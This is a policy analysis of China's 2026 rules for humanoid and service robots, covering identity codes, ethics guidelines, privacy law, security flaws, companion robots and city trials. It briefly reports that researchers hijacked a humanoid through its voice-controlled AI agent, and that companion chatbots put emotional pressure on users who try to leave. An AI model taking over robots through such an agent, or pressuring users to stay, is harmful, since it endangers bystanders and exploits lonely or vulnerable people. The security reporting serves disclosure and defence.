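| Repair | A qualified service company; for key parts, authorisation, a new link to the code and a retest |
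| Scrapping | Erased data, cancelled account links and safe disposal of the battery; no refurbishing for resale |

The repair rule addresses one weakness of certificates by requiring a robot to pass a test again after a repair such as a new knee. No equivalent rule for software appears in the published accounts, although new control software may change the robot's behaviour more than a new knee would.

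By the launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from more than 100 companies. They covered over 200 models, roughly 50–60% of those in China at the time. Unitree had connected all its robots. This was a fast start, but codes are easy to issue in bulk and don't show that anyone is keeping the robots' records up to date.

Reports differ on how much the record contains. Chinese reports describe a technical file with the robot's main specifications, plus entries for events such as sales and repairs. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* also describes live data on joint wear, battery condition and precision of movement. But it credits the launch to an innovation centre in Hubei, so it may have confused the Beijing platform with a provincial project. Until MIIT confirms live monitoring, a buyer should assume that the platform is a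 register and that the maker keeps the detailed operating data.

Members of the public are supposed to see only basic facts. Officials plan "ID cards" that anyone can scan with a phone to find a robot's maker, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). It is less clear who can see the repair history. Xie Shaofeng, the MIIT official who chairs the committee, justified the system by saying that without trustworthy data it is hard to tell user error from a product defect. This argument works only if an injured person, an insurer or a court can get the record, and if the maker cannot secretly change it first.

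### Whether registration is voluntary

China's "digital ID" system for humanoid robots so far rests only on group standards, which bind only those who agree to follow them, according to Guangming Daily. More than 30 leading companies have signed up, as have Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but a maker that stays out can still sell its robots. A city or a state company could, however, refuse to buy a robot without a code.

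This may change soon. On 6 November 2026 MIIT published draft interim measures, open for comment until 5 December, that would give a code to every new robot, including industrial and service robots. A wheeled robot that carries dishes in a restaurant would get one, although the new humanoid standards do not apply to it. The draft would also make GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard for robot codes, binding on makers. Separately, MIIT's proposed mandatory standard on ethical design would require each humanoid to carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

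The two coding systems will need to be compatible. The code in the draft national standard has parts for the maker, product description, serial number and "other" information, while the humanoid code begins with a country. A different committee manages the national standard, which was still out for comment in November. MIIT should decide whether the 28,000 existing codes remain valid before makers issue many more, since a robot with two codes is harder to trace.

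A code could make certificates much more useful, although it will not make a robot safer by itself. If the public entry showed the certificate number, the approved uses and the software version that the laboratory tested, a hospital could scan a robot at the door and check whether the version on its screen matched the tested one. A maker that discovered a dangerous update could find every affected robot the same day.

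## Designing for human oversight, privacy, network security and limits on emotional attachment

A hospital can scan a robot's identity code to find out who made it, but nurses also need to know how to take control of the robot and what its cameras store. Two government texts deal with such questions. On 30 November 2026 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued advisory ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots. On 2 December MIIT proposed a mandatory standard on ethical design, which would bind makers of humanoids but is still only a project. For now the enforceable limits come from general laws on personal data and AI services, most of them written with phones and computers in mind.

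### The November 2026 ethics guidelines

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote the guidelines, which cover intelligent robots of any shape. As Xinhua summarises them, they ask for the following:

- A robot should carry an easily recognised mark showing that it is a robot. It must not hide this or imitate a person so closely that people are misled.
- People must be able to intervene, take over control, and pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing.
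- Developers of robots for children, older people or disabled people should carry out a separate risk assessment and guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation.
- Developers of long-term companions should assess how hard it would be for a user to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment.
- A robot that keeps learning needs its own oversight arrangements, which state what it may decide alone and where a person has to confirm.

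The guidelines also cover software updates, a weak point of robot certificates. Developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major update, or when a robot becomes more autonomous or moves to a new setting, according to Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026). The article quotes Li Tao of Nankai University as saying that oversight means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene.

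Li's definition limits how many robots one person can supervise. At the success rate and pace in Beijing's work-plan template, a robot fails about 2.4 times an hour. If each failure takes three minutes to resolve, eight robots keep one supervisor busy for 58 minutes of every hour. A supervisor assigned 20 robots could not handle all their failures, so the factory would lack effective human oversight.

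People's Daily reported that the ministry issued the guidelines as a reference for research institutions and researchers, so a company faces no penalty simply for ignoring them. The ministry used the same wording for its 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces.

Ethics review can still give them some force. The trial ethics review measures of 2023 make universities, hospitals, companies and research institutes responsible for reviewing their own projects, including any that use people as test subjects. An organisation doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk, which could well cover a humanoid on a hospital ward.

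Ten government departments added trial measures specifically for AI in April 2026. Ethics reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). A company without an ethics committee may be able to outsource the review, since the earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, allowed this.

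A committee could use the November guidelines as a checklist and refuse to let a care-home trial start until the robot has a working control that lets a person take over. But a company's own committee would be judging the company's product, and the guidelines cover research and development, so they give an owner little to rely on once the robot is in the home.

### The ethical design proposal as a set of tests

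MIIT's proposed standard would apply to robots on sale. The ministry's stated concerns, as quoted by Stan, include "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds". The main requirements in the table come from the guidelines and from Xinhua's account of the MIIT proposal. The design features and tests are suggestions, because none have been published for either document.

| Demand | Source | Possible design feature | Possible laboratory test |
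|---|---|---|---|
| People can tell it is a robot | Both | A light or label visible from every side, and spoken reminders | Ask strangers at several distances what they are looking at |
| People can take over | Guidelines | A pause button and a remote-control mode | Time the handover in mid-task and in mid-stride |
| Informed consent to data collection | Both | No recording until the user agrees | Refuse, then inspect the storage and network traffic |
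| Automatic protection in private settings | Proposal | Recording stops in bathrooms or when someone undresses | Stage such scenes and count the failures |
| Irreversible deletion at scrapping | Proposal | Encrypted storage, with a key the robot can destroy | Try to recover data from the memory chips |
| Confirmation before intimate contact | Proposal | A question the user must answer first | Answer yes, no, unclearly and not at all |
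| One-click switch for emotional mode | Proposal | A physical button | Have raters compare conversations before and after |
| No encouragement of dependence | Both | Training goals that exclude time spent and attachment | Partly testable, by counting attempts to keep a user talking |

How hard the marking requirement is to meet depends largely on its wording. Xinhua says the robot must indicate its identity continuously while it is on, whereas Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) also describes periodic reminders. A light can stay on all day without annoying anyone, but a blind person needs a sound, and someone with dementia may forget a spoken reminder within minutes. The laboratory should therefore include both groups among its testers.

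Taking over a walking robot is harder than taking over a chatbot. Cutting the power could make it fall, and a remote operator can't keep it upright over a slow connection. The operator should choose where the robot goes and what it picks up, and leave balance to the robot's own controller. A good test would break the connection halfway through a takeover to see what the robot does.

Protecting privacy is difficult because a robot may need its camera to detect that it should not be filming. A shutter over the lens would prevent filming but could leave a humanoid unable to see where it is walking, which is dangerous on a wet bathroom floor. A better design would keep the camera on for navigation, process the images inside the robot and store none of them. The owner could also mark the bathroom on the robot's map, so that privacy there would not depend on the robot recognising a half-dressed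 person.

If a robot relied only on recognising private scenes to avoid recording them, it would have to recognise them very reliably. A robot that meets four private scenes a day and recognises 95% of them still records one every five days on average. Showing even a 95% recognition rate takes 59 successes in a row, so a short demonstration in a showroom bathroom would prove very little.

Deletion is easy to test on the robot but hard to test elsewhere. Destroying the encryption key makes the stored data unreadable, and a laboratory can confirm this by removing the chips. But the laboratory cannot see copies on the maker's servers or remove a family's conversations from a model already trained on them. An inspector would have to audit the company to check for such copies or training.

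Deletion can also destroy evidence that MIIT's proposed standard on data recording would presumably preserve. An owner who scraps a robot the week after it injures a visitor could erase the record the visitor needs. The two standards could avoid this by requiring movement logs to be stored separately from household video and kept for a fixed period after any injury.

Requiring confirmation before intimate contact depends on a definition of "intimate". A hug from a companion robot probably counts, and washing a patient might too. A robot that asks permission before steadying someone who is falling will act too late. A care robot should therefore get consent to routine tasks in advance, stop whenever the person says no, and have a narrow exception for emergencies. The published summary does not cover who may confirm for a child or for an adult who can't understand the question.

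The emotional switch works fully only if the robot's emotional behaviour is a separate mode that can be turned off. In a robot that talks through a language model, warmth may come from the model's training as well as the maker's instructions, so the switch might change the robot's tone less than its label suggests. Raters who do not know which setting was on could check this by comparing pairs of transcripts. The laboratory should repeat the comparison after updates and check that none of them turns the mode back on without notice.

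Outside testers can also gather some evidence about whether a robot encourages dependence. In a 2025 study of companion apps, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that more than a third of chatbots' replies to users saying goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. A tester could say goodbye to a robot 300 times and count the replies that apply such pressure. If none did, and the goodbyes were varied enough, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The tester would still need access to the training records to learn what the maker had optimised the robot for.

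The proposal covers only humanoids, so it excludes a furry robot seal, even though people can become strongly attached to one. The November guidelines cover such a robot, but they are advisory.

### Personal data and AI rules that already apply

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already gives robot users some rights before the new standard takes effect. If a family buys a talking humanoid for a grandmother who lives alone, the maker needs her separate consent before processing sensitive data such as her face, her health or her precise movements. To process the data of a visiting grandchild under 14, the maker needs a parent's consent. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the company's previous year's turnover.

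The law exempts people who handle data for personal or family purposes, so it probably doesn't stop a daughter from watching her mother through the robot's camera. The Civil Code's privacy provisions may stop her, because they forbid filming someone in their home or another private space without consent and contain no general exception for relatives.

The rule for cameras installed in public places is stricter and fits robots badly. The cameras must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs, and the operator needs separate consent to use the images for any other purpose. A restaurant robot needs its camera to avoid obstacles such as chairs, which is not a public security purpose. One could argue that a moving robot is not "installed", or that it collects no personal information if it discards the images at once. The second argument is safer for the restaurant because it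 also gives diners some protection. Facial recognition rules in force since June 2025 also ban the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets, which matters for hotel delivery robots.

If the robot talks using generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration's 2023 interim measures apply to the service behind it. The measures require providers to take steps to keep children from relying on the service too much, so this part of the ethics guidelines already has a binding counterpart.

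The rules that best fit companion robots are the interim measures on human-like AI interaction, which five departments issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes them as the first rules to treat people's attraction to human-like AI as the central risk, and says they target services that offer continuing emotional interaction. A grandmother's companion robot would probably fall under them, while a delivery robot that says "excuse me" would not.

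Regulators wrote the draft of those measures, released in December 2025, largely with screens in mind. It would have required a pop-up or similar reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and it listed text, images, audio and video as the means of interaction, but not touch. Han Kun sees the measures as part of a larger system, with other rules for virtual characters and physical robots, and ethics review supporting them all. The rules for physical robots are still the least developed, since they consist mainly of MIIT's plan for standards.

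In May 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee added another reference text, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that it covers development, provision and use, and quotes a description of it as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

The same committee is working on a stronger, mandatory standard on basic security requirements for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Standardization Administration of China scheduled it on 27 June 2026, and the 18-month schedule runs to the end of December 2027. The Cyberspace Administration is in charge, and the named drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national centre for responding to network emergencies.

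The standard's title does not mention robots, and none of its three drafters makes them. Whether it will cover humanoids depends on how it defines an agent. A robot that hears "clear the table", plans the steps and carries them out is an agent in the ordinary sense, and it can do more damage by misunderstanding an instruction than software that manages a calendar. It would help if the drafters explicitly included robots and required outside commands to pass a physical safety check before a robot carries them out, which would fill a gap in MIIT's nine projects.

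### What security researchers found in Chinese robots

Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders could access commercial Chinese robots. The main public cases from 2025 and early 2026 involved several types of robot.

| Made public | Robot | Finding | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Unitree's Go1 robot dog | A remote-access service that outsiders could use over the internet | Said an outsider had obtained the service's key, and closed the service |
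| August 2025 | Pudu's delivery robots | Weak permission checks that let an outsider control other customers' robots | Fixed the flaw after the researcher contacted large customers |
| September 2025 | Unitree robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids | Flaws in wireless set-up that gave someone nearby full control and could spread between robots | Said it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates |
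| February 2026 | DJI's Romo robot vacuum | Access to thousands of other people's machines, including camera images | Issued two updates that month |

These were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as trusting anyone who held a valid key, and phone and web companies have known how to prevent them for years. The list depends on which robots researchers examined, and Unitree's are popular in laboratories because they are cheap, so it does not show that Chinese robots are less secure than others.

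Manufacturers responded unevenly to reports of security flaws. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the September 2025 flaws in Unitree's robots, published them after the company had stopped replying. Unitree issued a statement days later, but it did not apologise for any particular flaw or list which models and versions were safe, so owners could not tell from it whether their robots still needed an update. Pudu acted quickly only after restaurant chains had heard about the problem with its robots.

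Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, reported in September 2025 that the G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without telling the user. A maker can have good reasons to collect battery and joint data, such as spotting faults before someone gets hurt, but the owner should know about it and be able to refuse to share data the robot doesn't need. Foreign politicians have cited such findings in calls for bans.

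Attackers can take control of a robot through its AI. At the GEEKCon security contest in Shanghai later that year, Chinese researchers took over a humanoid through its voice-controlled AI agent, then used that robot to reach a second one that was not connected to the internet. Keeping a robot offline therefore helps but does not fully protect it.

Security flaws also undermine the usual functional safety calculations, which assume that parts fail at random. An attacker could cause thousands of dangerous failures in an afternoon, perhaps by removing the limit on robots' speed near people. A separate safety computer helps only if network commands cannot change it. Even an attacker who could only send a stop command might make a two-legged robot fall over.

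Chinese law already requires makers to deal with such flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company must report a flaw to MIIT within two days of learning of it and repair it promptly. Researchers normally may not publish the details before a fix exists, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. These restrictions keep instructions for exploiting a flaw away from criminals while owners are still exposed, but they also weaken the pressure of publicity, which seems to have made Pudu act. MIIT could make up for this by publishing the dates of every serious report and its fix for each model, without technical details.

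### Companion robots

The argument over emotional attachment became more urgent on 30 June 2026, when UBTech launched its U1 series of lifelike humanoids. A half-body version costs 119,800 yuan and a full-body one 169,800 yuan. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) put pre-orders at more than 13,361, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. Even if every customer chose the cheapest model, the orders would be worth 1.6 billion yuan.

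Within days, two industry bodies issued an initiative urging makers of companion humanoids to practise "technology for good". UBTech replied to the ethical concerns that its robots are "emotional companionship" devices, "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners", and that national policy encourages such products. The company is also helping to draft the ethics standard that would limit such products.

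Supporters of strict limits worry most about the combination of profit and intimacy. The U1's language model can recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, according to UBTech. A robot that detects its owner's loneliness can respond by offering comfort or by suggesting a paid upgrade. Children and people with dementia are the least able to tell the difference. The goodbye study shows that some companion apps already use this kind of emotional pressure, and a robot can add physical gestures such as reaching out a hand.

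Their second worry is that robots will replace human company. A family may visit an older relative less often once a robot keeps her company, and she may make less effort to see her neighbours. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks in 2025. By the end, those who used it most were lonelier, depended on it more and saw other people less. This is a warning sign, but lonely people may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

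One argument for companion robots is that many people have little company now. China has more than 300 million people aged 60 or over, and some of them speak to nobody for days. For them, the alternative to a robot may be a television. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Adults also form attachments to pets, and few people think the state should limit the time owners spend with them.

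The best evidence on frail people comes from a 2017 trial of PARO, a robotic seal much simpler than a humanoid. Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes either PARO, the same seal with its electronics switched off, or their usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more, but the switched-off seal did about as well on several measures of mood. Companionship from an object can therefore help, but a care home should ask for evidence that a humanoid costing 119,800 yuan helps residents more than a soft toy does.

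None of these studies tested a lifelike humanoid in someone's home for a year, so they can't settle the argument, but they suggest that the rules should distinguish warmth from manipulation. A ban on pressuring users to stay, spend money or keep secrets from their families would protect everyone without depriving lonely people of companionship. A limit on "excessive" companionship is harder to justify, because six hours a day could harm a teenager but be a relief to a bedridden person with no visitors.

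A sensible standard would set firm limits for children and let adults choose, with extra checks for adults who can't easily judge for themselves. It could also require makers to follow a sample of owners for a year, recording how lonely they feel and how often they see other people. If their contact with other people fell sharply, regulators would have good reason to tighten the limits.

The off switch protects an owner who wants some distance, but a relative who presses it without asking may take away something the owner relies on. In 2023 the American chatbot app Replika abruptly removed romantic features, and many users described the change as a bereavement. MIIT should let the owner control the switch wherever possible, and offer a gradual setting alongside the one-click version.

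A company can also end the relationship by going bankrupt. In December 2024 the American maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working when its servers shut down. Parents had to explain this to their children. Some of China's many humanoid makers will probably fail as well. The guidelines ask developers to provide a way to end a relationship, and this should include advance notice and enough software on the robot to keep it talking after the company closes.

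## Putting robots to work in cities: local laws, trial zones and service robots

A company needs a city's permission to run delivery robots along its streets, though a family can take a companion robot home without any. Provinces and cities also have to find workplaces for humanoids under the national deployment programme of June 2026. They compete for robot companies, and much of their policy consists of subsidies and test sites. Hangzhou passed China's first local law on embodied AI robots in December 2025, but Shenzhen's rules for driverless cars are a better model for robot safety.

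### What a city can decide for itself

A city can decide who gets subsidies, which public workplaces admit robots, where trials take place and what it buys, but it cannot exempt a robot from a mandatory national standard.

A city can also pass local regulations, which bind companies and can include fines. Zhejiang province must approve Hangzhou's regulations, and it took three months to approve the city's 2024 regulation on connected vehicles. Shenzhen has more freedom because it is a special economic zone. Its legislature can depart from the details of national law as long as it follows the basic principles, which helps with machines that national lawmakers did not foresee.

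Local standards are voluntary by default, but a regulation can make them binding. Shenzhen's regulation on connected vehicles, which the city amended in May 2026, bans the sale of driverless cars that are in neither the national product catalogue nor the city's own. To enter the city's catalogue, a car has to meet the local standard and pass a test at a laboratory the city recognises. A seller who breaks this ban forfeits the cars and pays a fine of three to five times their value. Shenzhen could use the same method for robots on pavements.

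Cities can act faster through public procurement because it needs no new law. For example, a city hospital can refuse to buy a humanoid until the supplier shows where the robot falls when someone presses the stop button.

### Four cities compared

The table's entries are about robots unless they mention cars. Hangzhou's entries on safety, testing, insurance and reporting come from the August 2025 draft of its robot regulation, which lawmakers revised before passing it.

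| | Beijing | Shanghai | Shenzhen | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Action plan for 2025–2027, February 2025 | Implementation plan, July 2025 to July 2028 | Action plan for 2025–2027, March 2025 | Regulation, in force since 1 May 2026 |
| Binds companies? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Money | Up to 500,000 yuan for a robot's first real use | Up to 50 million yuan per AI model project | Computing vouchers of up to 500 million yuan a year, citywide, for all AI | Up to 20 million yuan per project in one district |
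| Safety duties | National law | City to set up a risk assessment framework | Detailed city rules for driverless cars | Meet mandatory standards; supervision by risk and use |
| Testing before deployment | Laboratory report needed for the first-use grant | Encouraged before mass production | Compulsory for driverless cars | City to support test sites and supervised trials |
| Insurance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for driverless cars | Encouraged |
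| Incident reporting | National law | Not in the plan | Driverless cars: call the police and keep the data | Data leaks, but not injuries |

Shanghai has published the most detailed list of subsidies, in the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence* (2025). The city pays up to 30% of the cost of a model project and up to 20% of an application project, with a limit of 10 million yuan. A company that sells or leases robots can receive 5% of the contract value, up to 5 million yuan. A company that leads the drafting of a standard can receive up to 1 million yuan.

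Districts also offer money. Under its February 2026 measures, Minhang district pays up to 30% of a company's research spending on components such as joints and sensors, capped at 30 million yuan.

The Shanghai plan requires no safety test for any of these payments. Its only item on safety and ethics is a planned framework for assessing risks in important settings, which has no deadline. Beijing's first-use grant is much smaller but better designed, because it requires a laboratory report. Shanghai could add the same condition to its sales reward, preferably with a test of what the robot does when it loses power.

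### Which texts are binding

Shanghai's humanoid robot guidelines of July 2024 are voluntary. The Shanghai Law Society signed them with the city's AI industry association, its AI standardisation committee and others, according to IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines*. They ask designers to put human safety first and to include risk warnings and emergency response systems. The signatories cannot fine a maker for ignoring the guidelines, so it risks only its reputation.

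Shanghai has since added to the guidelines, but they are still not binding. The city's science and technology commission (上海市科委) lists two grading guides from 2024, one for humanoids and one for the development of embodied AI. The implementation plan followed in July 2025. Work on global guidelines for industrial embodied AI began on 17 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins at 2026 World AI* (2026).

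Shanghai does have a binding AI regulation from 2022, available in English as the Shanghai government's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It directs industry associations to strengthen self-regulation and provides for compliance reviews of listed high-risk AI products. Adding humanoids that work near the public to that list would improve safety more than issuing another set of guidelines.

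Hangzhou's robot regulation is binding, but much of it promotes the industry. The August 2025 draft had 48 articles, only four of them in the safety chapter, and no chapter on penalties. It required companies to meet mandatory standards, but there are none specifically for humanoids yet. It also required companies to report leaks of personal data, but not accidents in which a robot falls on someone.

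The most controversial part of the draft allowed an "observation period" in enforcement, when officials would start with reminders, warnings and meetings with the company, as long as public safety, data and consumers' rights were protected. This is reasonable for a missing form or a badly worded notice, but a robot that has knocked someone over should stop work until the cause is known. The draft did not say which breaches were too serious for a warning.

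The final regulation also includes "sandbox" supervision, meaning trials under flexible rules, and a coding system for tracing robots, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). A draft Hangzhou AI regulation supports embodied AI from research to mass production, according to 黄's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026). China News Service reported that by November the city had also issued guidance on legal risks for humanoid companies.

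Shenzhen's binding 2022 AI regulation puts the industry bureau in charge of both developing and supervising the AI industry, according to CSET's translation. MIIT has the same double role nationally.

### Trials among the public

During the October 2026 holiday, a 1.8-metre humanoid called DR02 helped traffic police at road junctions near Hangzhou's West Lake. Dushi Kuaibao, a local newspaper, reported that staff from the robot's maker, Deep Robotics, brought it in a crate and spent half an hour adjusting it. An employee then steered it over a pedestrian crossing and back, and it stepped down from the kerb steadily. It made a heart sign for a tourist and told riders to put on helmets and move back behind the line.

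An operator controlled the robot's walk and police officers were already managing the junctions, which were both useful precautions. However, a robot of that height can hit anyone within about 1.8 metres if it topples, and it is hard to keep that much space clear at a busy crossing. The newspaper does not mention a barrier. A robot that only reminds riders about helmets could do so from a fixed stand or a wide wheeled base until its maker has shown that it falls safely.

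Hangzhou wants many more trials. Hangzhou Daily reported in September that the city had opened public services and factories to robots on a large scale and that a robot traffic police unit was on duty. Under a separate draft regulation, which the city's legislature discussed on 27 October, officials would regularly publish lists of settings where companies can test new products. The draft would also encourage state companies and public institutions to offer their sites.

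Companies can test and train robots away from the public first. Hangzhou's Xihu district has a pilot testing platform for humanoids, an outdoor training ground and a branch of the national robot testing centre (Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou builds 'global home port' for robotics industry* (2026)). Shenzhen has gone further in adapting the city to robots, publishing a framework plan in December 2025 for the country's first "robot-friendly" demonstration zone (Global Times' *Shenzhen to open China's first 'robot-friendly' demonstration zone* (2025)).

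Smooth ramps and lifts that robots can call would also help people in wheelchairs. But operating only in a zone with these features doesn't show that a robot can handle an ordinary street with broken paving and parked bicycles, so its permit for the zone should not count as evidence that it is safe elsewhere.

### Getting a delivery robot onto the street

A company in Hangzhou that wants a wheeled robot to deliver lunches from restaurants to an office park cannot get a single licence for the whole trip.

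1. **Divide the route by who controls the ground.** The manager of the office park can let the robot in. On roads and cycle lanes the traffic police have to agree. Pavements are the least certain part, because national traffic law reserves them for pedestrians and has no clear category for a delivery robot.
2. **Find out whether the robot is a vehicle.** Hangzhou's 2024 regulation covers "functional driverless vehicles" as well as cars. The term usually means slow machines without a driver's cab that deliver goods or sweep streets. A small pavement robot may not qualify, so its owner should get a written answer from the city.
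3. **Apply for a road trial.** Cities usually share this decision between the industry, transport and traffic police departments. For a driverless car in Shenzhen, the company needs the departments' confirmation and a temporary number plate from the police. Testing without them can bring a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan.
4. **Agree on the conditions.** Shenzhen publishes the roads, areas and hours of its car trials and puts up signs. A delivery robot also needs a speed limit, a maximum load and a person who can reach it quickly if it blocks a wheelchair.
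5. **Arrange insurance and records.** Cars in Shenzhen must keep at least 90 seconds of data and video from before an accident or fault, and store it for 30 days or more. The same rule would suit a delivery robot.
6. **Start small.** The company can run one robot with an attendant walking behind it, and add more after the city has seen the record of stops and collisions.

After the launch, the traffic police handle the robot's behaviour on the road, and the market regulator handles product defects. Responsibility can be divided further. 深圳市人民政府's *2026年团体标准创新实践“揭榜挂帅”项目榜单*, Shenzhen's 2026 list of planned association standards, assigns functional driverless vehicles to the office for new-energy vehicles, street-sweeping robots to the urban management bureau, and the safety of remote driving for slow driverless machines to a district bureau. A company whose robot both sweeps streets and makes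 deliveries could need advice from all three.

Beijing's self-driving demonstration zone adopted a simpler solution in 2021. It gave delivery vehicles their own codes and let them use the road under rules for non-motorised vehicles. Companies would save time if they could apply to one office that forwarded the application to the others, and no safety checks would be removed.

### Bringing a care robot into a nursing home

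A care robot needs fewer permissions to work in a care home than a delivery robot needs to travel on city streets. The home's managers decide whether to admit it, and they do not need a special city permit for robots.

The first question is whether the robot is a medical device. A robot that treats patients or helps them recover from an injury may need approval from the drug and medical device regulator before sale, while one that carries trays or chats with residents normally does not. The difference can be small. A community health centre in Hangzhou uses a massage robot that locates 74 acupuncture points and detects changes in force of 0.1 newtons, about the weight of 10 grams, according to People's Daily Online. For a robot like this, the maker's description of its purpose can determine which rules apply.

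The civil affairs department supervises care homes. Since 2022, a mandatory national standard on service safety has applied to them. It covers dangers such as scalds and falls, but was written with human carers in mind. In April 2026 the Ministry of Civil Affairs asked for comments on two more mandatory standards, including one on basic requirements for care homes, according to Han Kun's list of new rules. The basic requirements are a good place to add conditions for robots, because they would bind care homes even while standards for humanoids remain voluntary.

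The home should set its own conditions in the meantime:

- Residents or their legal representatives agree to the robot's tasks and cameras.
- A carer stays in the room whenever the robot touches someone.
- A two-legged robot keeps at least its own height away from beds and walking frames, unless a frame is holding it up.
- Staff record every fall, unexpected movement and emergency stop, even if nobody is hurt.

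Permission therefore depends more on where a robot operates than on how dangerous it is. A 50 kg delivery robot moving at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, has 49 joules of kinetic energy, less than a tenth of what a falling humanoid can release. Cities could correct this by requiring care homes to notify the civil affairs department before using a robot that walks or that touches residents, and to send the department a copy of their risk assessment.

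### Insurance

China Youth Daily reported in August 2026 that buyers worry they will break a robot or be unable to pay for the damage it does. City governments have mostly responded by encouraging insurers to cover robots. In its draft, Hangzhou asked insurers to develop products that share the risk among robot developers, manufacturers, sellers and users, but did not require anyone to buy insurance.

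Under one early policy, a university business incubator in Hubei province insured two 60 kg humanoids in November 2025 for a premium of about 5,000 yuan each, according to the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). The maximum payout was 500,000 yuan. If that limit applies to each robot, the premium is about 1% of the cover, so the insurer would break even if it paid one full claim a year for every 100 robots, ignoring its costs and smaller claims.

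The limit is enough to cover most broken robots but not the worst injuries. Chinese courts normally base compensation for a death on 20 years of average urban income, or about 1.1 million yuan nationally. A city that requires insurance for public trials should therefore set minimum coverage well above 500,000 yuan per person.

It should also check what the insurance policy covers. *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网2026版）* (2026), a set of policy terms from the online insurer ZhongAn (众安保险), covers damage to the robot from collisions, toppling and operators' mistakes. It excludes robots that are a means of transport, which may rule out some delivery machines. This type of policy pays only for damage to the robot, so the owner needs liability insurance to cover injuries to other people.

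Shenzhen already requires the owner of a driverless car to have both compulsory traffic insurance and third-party liability insurance before registering it. Requiring liability insurance for robots in public places too would protect bystanders and give insurers a reason to ask how each model falls. Insurers could then charge less for a robot with a safe stop, which would reward makers for building one.

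### What local trials have taught national rule-makers

Several national rules resemble earlier local ones. Shanghai published its grading guides about two years before MIIT issued a national scale for humanoids' intelligence. Hangzhou's lawmakers were considering a coding system for robots in October 2025 (Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou to introduce China's first local legislation on embodied intelligent robots* (2025)), seven months before MIIT's committee launched its registry in Beijing. The ministry may not have copied either city, since many of the same companies and institutes advise both levels of government.

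Local influence on national standards is clearer when a local body drafts them, as Beijing's innovation centre did for the standard on motion control. Practical problems also influence standards. The proposed standard for humanoids in electrical substations responds to the trouble that operators had with wheeled robots on site. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports that it would set specifications in eight areas and rules for managing the whole deployment.

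Local rules for robots should eventually change the way Shenzhen's rules for driverless cars did. The city's 2022 regulation defined the levels of automation itself, but the 2026 amendment deleted those definitions and referred to national standards instead. Early local definitions let trials begin, and dropping them later spares makers having to meet a different one in every city. Hangzhou should do the same with its robot codes if the national system proves workable.

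Cities have so far contributed more on definitions, codes and performance than on injuries. To learn about injuries, MIIT would need every trial to record the same data, such as hours near people, falls, emergency stops and near misses. Suppose ten cities each ran 20 robots for 1,000 hours each without a serious injury. With data from one city, MIIT could conclude only that the serious injury rate was probably below one per 6,700 robot-hours or so. Pooling the data from all ten would lower that limit to about one per 67,000, provided that the robots and tasks were similar.

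### Whether competition weakens safety conditions

Competition between cities is intense. MLex's *Chinese cities Shanghai, Hangzhou step up race to lead in embodied AI* (2025) reports that the two cities are following moves by Beijing and Guangdong. Inland cities have joined in, including Chongqing, where seven departments issued support measures in December 2024.

Some evidence suggests that this rewards leniency, so a city that requires brakes and fall tests could lose a factory to one that offers an observation period. The head of the company that makes the massage robot told People's Daily Online that Shangcheng district's open settings and tolerant policies made it the best place to launch. Hangzhou finished its regulation in less than a year, after lawmakers visited companies such as Unitree and revised clauses to suit business needs. The city's official explanation of the draft cites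 companies' growing calls for support as a reason for the law.

But a city can also compete by helping companies prove that their robots are good. On 25 August 2026 Hangzhou's market regulator launched a consortium for embodied AI quality and standards. During its trial phase the group developed and checked 76 test methods for humanoids, Hangzhou Daily reported. It also worked with international bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, so that makers could design for foreign rules from the start. Exporters have to pass demanding tests abroad, so a city that can run those tests offers a service they need.

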